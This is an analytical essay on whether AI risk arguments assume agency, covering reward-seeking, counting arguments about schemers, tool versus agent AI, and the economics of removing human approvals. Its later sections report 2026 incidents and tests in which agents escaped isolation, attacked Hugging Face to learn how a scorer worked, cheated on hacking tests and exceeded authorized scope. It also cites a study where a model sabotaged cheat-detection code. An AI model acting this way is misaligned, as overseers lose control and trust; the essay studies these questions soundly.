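The fullest version of this argument is in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, it could press the button itself, but it has no obvious reason to, because training has so far strengthened its thoughts about rubbish rather than buttons. Similarly, if the room were blue during training, we wouldn't expect the robot to want blue walls.

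One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but adds that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If a system gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours systems that seek reward, systems that seek the object and systems that seek red things. We can't tell from the high reward which kind we have.

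Turner later limited the essay's argument to a family of methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a learned model of its environment. He also hadn't analysed systems that start out as trained language models, as most agents now do. Critics object that language models often exploit flaws in how people score them, which is called reward hacking and looks a lot like seeking reward. Some reward hacking may be reward seeking, but a simulated claw described by Ngo and colleagues may have learned only a movement that people approved of. People rewarded the claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball.

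Turner accepts that training can produce goals, though his argument is sometimes mistaken for an objection to that idea. He expects the robot to steer toward a future in which the rubbish has been put away, and he uses instrumental convergence to argue that it would avoid the reward button to protect that aim. But he denies that the goal will be reward, and he sees no reason to think that real trained systems approach AIXI, the reward maximizer at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. *AI Goals Forecast*, by the *AI 2027* forecasters, leaves open whether the goal will be reward. It lists high scores, things that merely accompanied high scores, and generally useful things like power among the goals that training might give the imagined system Agent-3.

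Drexler points out that a system's own persistence isn't a training target, but training can also strengthen tendencies that aren't part of any objective. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training might consistently reinforce doing so. Similarly, an agent that lets its program crash halfway through a task usually gets no reward, which is a reason to keep running until the task is over, but not afterwards. Drexler lists reinforcement learning among the routes to what he calls contingent agency, so he and the defenders of this reply disagree mainly about how often training will lead to it and how easily developers can prevent it.

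### Counting possible goals

If training can produce many different goals, we may be able to estimate the danger by counting them. Carlsmith made this kind of argument in a later report on "schemers", which are models that behave well in training to gain power later. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific goals, but almost any long-range goal could motivate a schemer. So there are in some sense more possible schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

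Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers by training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so almost none of the functions that get those 992 problems right also get even half of the others right. By the same counting, networks should almost never learn to add. They do learn, because training doesn't pick a function at random.

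Some readers answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn addition, and we might still expect them to learn strange goals. Another reader asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about it are wrong.

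A more interesting answer is that adding examples narrows down which functions a system could have learned, but not which goals a schemer could have. In Ngo and colleagues' illustration, a system that has the wrong objective and plans only one step ahead will act on that objective during training, and training will change it. A system that plans far ahead can keep its objective by behaving as its trainers wish until training is over. This is a good reason not to trust behaviour in training, but it assumes a system that already has long-range goals and knows it is in training, so it can't explain how training produced those goals.

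*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about drawing a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the chord. A reader objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable way of drawing goals. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. It seems right to conclude, as the author does, that counting provides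 some evidence, but less of it the further the method of counting is from how developers actually train systems.

Even a sound counting argument would only show which goals to expect from a system that has goals. Belrose and Pope's other argument bears more directly on whether systems will have them. They hold that talk of an AI's goals is a way of summarizing its behaviour, and that finding an "objective" inside a system needn't let us predict what it will do. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system counts as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. If it compared vastly more plans, they think it would find odd ones that the second program wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning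 the operating room forever and never operating, but they don't think it would blackmail the hospital.

The example shows that a system can run a powerful internal search without pursuing an outcome in the world. But it doesn't show that every trained system will be like this, since one with a better model of lawsuits might find plans that really prevent them. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is surprisingly confident, since they also say it is an open question which patterns from the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

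### What experiments show about acquired goals

A habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour in the situations where a system learned to act, so researchers have to change the situation to tell them apart.

Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program ran to the right instead of collecting it. They also trained a program to open boxes with keys in levels that had more boxes than keys. In levels with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

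Both programs stayed competent while doing the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but "habit" may be the better word, because a program can run to the right, past obstacles, without predicting where that will get it. A reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed out that the CoinRun problem went away when the coin's position varied in just a couple of percent of training episodes.

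Other researchers have looked for planning inside networks. Ngo and colleagues describe a car-racing program that learned to predict the results of its actions without being trained to predict anything, and a network whose apparent planning carried over to harder problems than those it had trained on. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues analyzed some small networks similar to language models and found an internal objective with a simple algorithm for optimizing it. These networks had learned to optimize, but their objective was to fit the sequence of data they were given, not to affect the world.

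Large language models can also learn behaviour that depends on a cue. According to Ngo and colleagues, Hubinger and others trained models in 2024 to behave well or badly depending on the date they were given, and the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. But the researchers trained the models to do this deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by itself.

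An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, comes closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where it could cheat in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time.

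The misbehaviour carried over to quite different situations, so it was more than a habit of cheating on tests. But it doesn't look like the pursuit of one fixed outcome. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as readily but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. If the rewards alone had given it a goal, the wording of the instructions shouldn't have mattered so much. The model seems to have learned something more like what sort of character it was supposed to be.

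## The reply that economic competition produces agents

Even if training never gave a system goals by accident, companies might build agents on purpose because agents earn them more money. The fourth reply to the charge rests on this prediction. People were already debating it in 2012, when they disagreed about whether anyone needed to build agents.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would best promote some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out.

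His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick her into taking the first. He thought almost all software worked like this or easily could, because programmers can leave out the instructions for acting on the result. He therefore expected very capable AI to run as a tool by default. He distinguished such a tool from an agent that people lock in a box and force to answer questions, because a tool has no motives to restrain.

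But plenty of ordinary software acts without a person's approval. A car's stability control brakes a wheel before the driver knows she is skidding, and she wouldn't want it to wait for her permission. Whether programmers leave the last step to a person depends on how much the person contributes and how long she takes, and both could change as AI improves.

Karnofsky also objected to how AI was defined, seven years before Drexler's report. Omohundro had written in 2008 that an artificial intelligence, whatever its design, has "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky complained that the premise that AI will be an agent "seems embedded in its very definition of AI". Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, thought Karnofsky was wrong about tool AI but agreed that the institute hadn't answered him clearly in writing.

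Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching them. This reply is about what to do in a race, and gives no reason to think the race won't happen.

A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes how a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent without the tool wanting to become one. Suppose you ask a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources you have. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most useful one, so the best plan may be to let it act. If you follow that advice, the tool becomes an agent.

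### The cost of asking a person

The essayist Gwern gave the fullest version of the economic reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He thinks mainly customers and companies want tool AIs to become agents. His first argument applies Amdahl's law, from computing. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up more of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less. For instance, if a human check takes half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

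The same thing happens in office work. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and the AI needs 1 minute for each step while a later version needs only 6 seconds. If a person spends 2 minutes approving each step, the approvals take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

| Arrangement | AI's working time | Approval time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI, a person approves every step | 200 min | 400 min | 600 min |
| Fast AI, a person approves every step | 20 min | 400 min | 420 min |
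| Fast AI, a person approves every 20th step | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min |
| Fast AI, no approvals | 20 min | 0 min | 20 min |

If a person has to approve every step, making an AI ten times as fast speeds up the whole task only about 1.4 times. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company loses by keeping the approvals. But checking only every 20th step saves 95% of the time that dropping the approvals entirely would save. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build systems that can work for a while on their own, but a much weaker reason to stop supervising them altogether.

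Approvals also prevent mistakes. If the person's time costs 60 dollars an hour, 400 minutes of it costs 400 dollars. If checking every step cuts the chance of a serious error from 5% to 1%, it pays for itself whenever the error would cost more than 10,000 dollars. A sensible company would therefore stop checking every step when the task is tidying a spreadsheet, but not when it is moving a pension fund. However, the company may count only its own losses and drop checks that mainly protect other people.

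Gwern adds that people can eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer propose moves and contributed a lot by choosing among them. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because a person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

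Customers also tend to want results more than advice. A driver would rather be taken to the destination than given directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that expires in a few microseconds. Gwern's best commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that chose recommendations for their later effects. One of the researchers called this "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and explained that the new system could lead users toward "a different state". The new system was an agent in the sense that matters here because it chose videos for their effects on users.

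Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents by companies. He predicts only that there will always be pressure to adopt them.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

His second argument is that agents will also be better thinkers, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, to the nearest degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each experiment shows only whether a sample melts at one temperature. If somebody picks the temperatures at random, it will take something like 1,000 experiments. A program that picks them itself can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time, so ten experiments are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

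Gwern finds the same advantage throughout AI research. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and learning from the results of moves that no human had played. Systems also do better when they can choose how long to work on a problem, or when software searches for better ways to design them.

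Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and just answer questions. This seems right about the best possible systems, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But it doesn't show that agents will be the cheapest systems to build, and he says they are harder to implement and can need far more computing power to train.

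The bigger problem is that his list of actions includes a network's choice of which words in a sentence to focus on. A translation program can make that choice without wanting anything after the translation is done, so most of the second argument supports agency in a much looser sense than the argument for catastrophe needs. The second argument comes closer to supporting the necessary kind of agency when a system's choices affect the world outside the computer, such as when it orders laboratory experiments, but even then the system may only be trying to answer one question.

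Language models learned most of what they know by predicting text that people had already collected, so a system can become very capable without choosing its own data. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only this way, could imitate an agent. This ability helps explain why developers can easily turn a model into an agent by adding tools and a software loop.

Carlsmith had made a similar point about cost in his 2021 report, as one of three reasons to expect agentic planners. The first is that many valuable jobs consist of making plans and carrying them out. The second is that even for other jobs, the cheapest method might be to train one general planner and adapt it. The third is that planning might appear as a by-product when developers make systems more sophisticated, which is the reply from training again. The second reason means that a company with a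 good general agent may use it even to translate contracts, which doesn't require an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares now make the commercial argument as well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

### Drexler on what a general agent would add

Drexler agrees that companies will build agents. The AI services he describes include stable agents with bounded tasks, such as driving a car. But in section 12 of his 2019 report, he denies that there is a compelling practical reason to build a *general* agent that directs and improves itself. He argues that no single service needs every ability, and that development services can create whatever new service someone wants, so a general agent would add nothing.

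So his disagreement with Gwern is narrower than it looks. As Gwern would expect, a self-driving car is better than a route planner for someone who just wants to get home, but it is still a bounded service.

Drexler's conclusion is also close to true by definition, because he counts any useful thing an agent might do as another service. The remaining question is whether a general agent or a collection of services costs less. A user has to tell a general agent what she wants only once, whereas someone has to coordinate the services. Drexler answers that another service can coordinate them, through a single interface that hides the complexity. But a coordinator that accepts one broad request and directs other systems for months starts to look like a general agent.

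He doesn't claim that nobody will build a general agent. He thinks military and economic competition don't require general agents, but that people will probably build them out of scientific curiosity and because doing so is an old dream, "unless actively prevented". A widely available set of superhuman services would also make them easier to build. According to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, anyone who can build an aligned general system can probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods. Section 12 therefore gives us a reason to expect that general agents will be fewer or arrive later, but not that nobody will build them.

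### Fast decisions and important ones

In section 27, Drexler expects competition to push people to let AI control fast, "tactical" actions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because anyone who waits for a human will lose. Strategic decisions, by contrast, have higher stakes and usually allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as the best result. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose between.

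People can keep that choice and still respond quickly. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could pick from a list of good options by instinct. Drexler also expects senior people to hold on to their authority because they want to, unless somebody more powerful removes them.

The history of advanced chess is a reason to doubt this. Human players picked from a list of excellent moves suggested by a computer, and eventually they would have done better to let the computer pick. If AI became better than executives at choosing strategies as well as proposing them, a company that let its AI choose might beat one that didn't.

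Drexler's best defence is that a company or a country has to decide what it wants, whereas chess players all want to win. A board might have to weigh profit against the closure of a town's only factory. An AI system could predict the effects of the closure very accurately, but the board would still have to decide how much to care about the town. This gives people a lasting role in choosing aims, though a smaller one in judging which plan will achieve them.

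The law can also keep people involved. Drexler points out that law and institutional rules require human oversight of much biomedical research, so he treats oversight as part of the task. A drug company can't get ahead of its rivals by skipping a step that regulators require of all of them.

People may still keep the formal decision but lose control over what it leads to. A manager may approve a trading strategy once and then leave software to make a million trades under it. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up huge losses, and argues that firms in that business can't afford enough people in the loop to step in quickly. The software's fast decisions were enough to ruin the firm, even though people still set its strategy.

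### What companies are doing in 2026

Companies could run more agents, let each agent work longer between checks, or let agents decide what the company should aim for. Gwern's argument from speed implies the first two fairly directly. Drexler can accept both and would be wrong only if companies also let agents decide their aims, so evidence of the first two doesn't show whether Gwern or Drexler is right.

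Large companies, at least, are using AI agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, carried out in May and June. Among respondents from organizations with annual revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40% said their organization was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. If competition were forcing every company to adopt agents, we might expect some growth there too, though small companies may just be slower to adopt them.

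Tools are still more common than agents. In the same survey, 47% said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. And Tinkoff and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. A program that processes refunds could meet that definition without having any goal after it pays the refund.

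The figures for profit are less favourable to the economic reply. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. If agents already gave companies a decisive advantage, that share should have risen along with the number of agents. But competition can hide the benefit. If every company in an industry uses agents to cut costs and then lowers its prices, profits may not rise, yet a company that refused to adopt agents would lose customers. Companies may also be adopting agents because they expect to profit later. We can't tell from this kind of survey which explanation is right.

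Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the companies getting the most from AI tend to redesign how they work instead of adding AI to their existing processes. Amdahl's law would predict this, since speeding up one step saves little time if the rest of the process stays slow.

The clearest case of the approval problem comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. Anthropic describes this as an instance of Amdahl's law. So the pressure Gwern described is real, but in June 2026 people were still doing the review, even though it was slowing the company down.

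By September, Anthropic had reported in a post on the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main research platform. If each agent needed a 2-minute approval every hour, the company would need 1,000 people doing nothing else. At that scale, agents have to do most of their work without step-by-step approval.

Agents also seem to be getting more independence. In 2025, Anthropic found that more users were trusting Claude with entire tasks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. In the September 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. This large increase over six months goes well beyond having more agents do the same small jobs. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and humans still supervise the work. Claude may also lead a project without deciding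 the organization's overall purpose, as a postdoc can in a laboratory.

There is much less evidence that companies are handing over strategic decisions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in the McKinsey survey, agents had most often reached the scaling phase in IT (12%), knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). The figure for strategy and corporate finance was below 10%, and agents in a strategy department may only be preparing the analysis. These figures fit Drexler's forecast so far, but people also have good reason to keep strategic decisions while AI is still worse at making them, so a better test of the forecast will come if AI improves.

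Anthropic has described a future in which people keep control of direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. (Anthropic's own figure for May was over 80%.) Each person would oversee the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes, or as little as half a minute, to check what one worker would have done all day. People could still set the aims, but they would have to rely on other AI systems to tell them whether the work served those aims.

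### The pauses of 2026

Competition is not the only force acting on leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work this summer while rivals carried on, after agents broke into other organizations' systems. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

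These costly decisions support Gwern's concession that fear of disaster can slow the adoption of agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have reasons to keep control. But the pauses came after the break-ins, which suggests that competition had already pushed the companies past the point where they could be confident in their safeguards. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. In June, Anthropic had called for a verifiable worldwide way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, as The Next Web reports. It would have had less need for this if it thought it could stop alone without losing much.

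In late September OpenAI went further and announced a pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Without tools, a model can still answer questions, so this was in effect a temporary return to Karnofsky's tool AI. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident it has additional safeguards in place. How long it keeps to the pause while its rivals release agents will be better evidence of how strong competition is than the decision to pause.

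## Whether competence at long tasks already amounts to pursuing goals

The economic reply predicts that companies will give agents longer and longer jobs. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. If he is right, any system that can do these jobs will also pursue goals. This is the strongest answer to the charge of assuming agency, because agency would follow from what long tasks require, however anyone defines intelligence.

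Soares's examples of long tasks are large, novel engineering projects and long book series full of foreshadowing. Anyone attempting something big keeps running into surprises. A system that switched targets after every surprise would rarely hit its original target, so a system that succeeds has to keep returning to it. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which is also how he and Yudkowsky use the word in the supplement to their book. He paraphrases Yudkowsky's example that we wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

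A review appended to Soares's post points out that someone worried about AI is relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-range goals by themselves, while an investor who wants an AI that can run a company sees this as a defect and pays engineers to fix it. The more those engineers succeed, the more reason the first person has to worry.

### A coding agent and three obstacles

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing records to a new database, and to finish when all 40 tests pass. A software package the agent needs no longer exists, so it finds a substitute. It then finds 300 old records with dates in the wrong format and writes a converter. When the server runs out of space, it moves the records in batches. Nobody foresaw these problems, and the agent had to change its plan each time, but it kept working toward 40 passing tests.

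An agent that completes a long task couldn't realistically have followed a complete plan written in advance. If each of 20 steps can turn out in 10 ways, a plan that covers every case needs 10²⁰ branches. It is far easier to look at what happened after each step and then choose the next one. Longer tasks also require agents to recover from obstacles more reliably. An agent that gets past each obstacle 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting past three, but only a 21% chance of getting past 30.

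Soares writes that to imagine AI succeeding at such tasks without more wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". It would be a contradiction only if "wanting" means whatever a system does to finish long tasks, and then we would have learned nothing about AI. Calling it a surprise implies instead that long tasks could in principle be done some other way but probably won't be. Soares also says the connection feels "almost tautological", which again leaves his argument open to the charge that it assumes agency by definition.

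But the second claim doesn't depend on the first, and it could turn out to be false. A car factory can build thousands of cars by fixed steps because its managers prevent surprises. A novelist can foreshadow an ending by choosing it first and then planting hints. So a task can be long without requiring much recovery from surprises. For tasks like the database job, though, Soares seems right that competence requires persistent steering. That claim is about the tasks, so it doesn't depend on how "intelligence" is defined.

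### Assigned results and lasting goals

The coding agent was working toward a result the company chose, and once the tests pass, it has nothing left to steer toward. This counts as wanting in Soares's sense, but whoever writes the request controls what the agent wants. If the company had asked for a different result, the agent would have steered toward that one instead.

Soares then describes a system that has become extremely good at removing obstacles and is pursuing something its makers never intended. When they try to shut it down, he writes, "you're just another wrench." But persistence alone doesn't make a system treat people this way. If the coding agent's target is "the records are in the new database", an order to stop gets in the way. If its target is "do what the company wants done with the records", the same order means the target has changed. Both agents would get past the missing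 package, the bad dates and the full server equally well, so we can't tell from their skill which one would resist.

The long-range aim might not belong to the AI. In a six-month project, for example, a person might review the AI's work every hour and score it by how much it seems to help. The AI could learn to do an hour's work that looks good to the reviewer, while only the reviewer cares about the result in six months. The person and the AI together do pursue the six-month aim, as a defender of the argument can point out, but the person can still call off the project.

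The review of Soares's post adds that a system might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. People manage this at least sometimes, but nothing about long tasks guarantees that AI will.

So the disagreement is about whether a system has a final goal that outlasts its task. Four tests would help to tell:

| Test | What we'd expect if it only pursues its task | What would suggest something more |
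|---|---|---|
| After the task is complete | It stops or waits for a request | It keeps working toward some outcome |
| When someone tells it to stop | It stops with the task unfinished | It delays, hides or resists |
| Across separate tasks | Its aims change with the request | It favours the same outcome whatever the request |
| When the rules forbid the only effective means | It reports that it can't finish | It breaks the rules |

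Breaking the rules is the weakest sign of a lasting goal, because an agent that cares only about today's task can also have a good reason to break them. But it does show that the task isn't bounded in the way Drexler needs, with limits on the means as well as the result. Good behaviour on all four tests wouldn't rule out a lasting goal, since a system that had one might be waiting for a better opportunity to pursue it.

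### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can do by how long a human expert would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

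That is at least a sixteenfold increase, but the second figure is very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also corrected an error in its method in March, between the two measurements. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model worked alone for 16 hours.

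Horizons capture some of what Soares is talking about. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals another problem. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task. So agents with longer horizons are probably better at recovering from surprises. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its researchers found that agents do worse on messier ones.

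The horizon figures don't show whether agents also have goals that outlast their tasks. METR scores whether the agent succeeded at the task, so a system inclined to stop and one inclined to carry on can get the same score. We have to look for evidence of the difference in how agents behave when their work goes wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

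Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. Another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These rough classifications come from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check them in detail.

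OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but on either account the agents were pursuing a passing grade. In July, OpenAI said its models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit a particular flaw and they pursued the grade that doing so would earn. This fits Soares's view that a system can steer persistently toward something other than the target its makers chose.

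The agents clearly failed the test about forbidden means. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part for that reason, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which made persistence dangerous. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests. These were 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. An agent could be more likely to take part in the messaging and the break-in the harder its task was and the more reasoning it had done. Soares's argument would lead us to expect this, because a system that keeps looking for a way past every obstacle will eventually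 consider ways that its instructions rule out.

Some of the effort also continued after the agents that began it had finished. One agent that was short of time passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after their own runs had ended, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. An agent that cared only about its own grade would have had no reason to help others after its run. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they had already spoiled their chances. But Wijk and colleagues also found agents helping others at some risk to themselves.

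This went beyond pursuing an individual task, but it needn't have involved a lasting final goal. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the main model for persistence and collaboration between agents. Helping other agents may therefore be a trained disposition, which Drexler would call contingent agency. The shared projects were also still aimed at passing the same test. One agent that had coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the break-in turned up nothing that would help with the test.

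Nobody directly ordered the agents to stop, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have obeyed. Many of the runs ended at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this could amount to manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Because it had asked for the others' view, this doesn't show whether it would accept a veto it didn't want.

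The instructions and software around a model also made a large difference. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. If a system held a goal across all its tasks, we would expect its behavior to change less. A system could hide such a goal, but the agents mostly wrote openly about their attempts to fool the scorer, and neither investigation found much evidence that they were trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

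### Rule-breaking in the British tests

One unusual incident can't show how common such behaviour is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested for it more systematically. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

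Astra is the more capable model, so a defender can cite this as evidence that rule-breaking rises with competence. But OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for one comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The models' ranking reverses between the two tests. OpenAI has an interest in the favourable result, but both results could be accurate. Developers may have trained Astra out of one kind of overreach without affecting another, which would be hard to explain if rule-breaking were simply a by-product of competence.

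Other results from the institute also show no simple relation. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of its hacking tests sometimes used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Mythos Preview, the model with the 16-hour horizon, cheated least. Five models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and Soares didn't claim that better agents cheat more. An agent can be very persistent about a task and still treat the rules as part of it. But this is the possibility his critics care about, and it means developers may be able to make agents more competent without making them less obedient.

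Researchers also must be sure that an agent knows the rules. In August, UK AISI reported on 122 test runs in which agents had access to the real internet, and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests in 10 of the runs. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Some of the 19 actions may therefore show poor judgement about unclear limits, which is a safety problem but weaker evidence that an agent will break a rule it understands.

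### When a task is long enough to be dangerous

Critics can fairly say that none of this evidence shows a final goal that outlasts the task. The agents were trying to pass a test because OpenAI had given them one. No agent here clearly pursued an outcome of its own across unrelated assignments, or kept going after achieving its aim.

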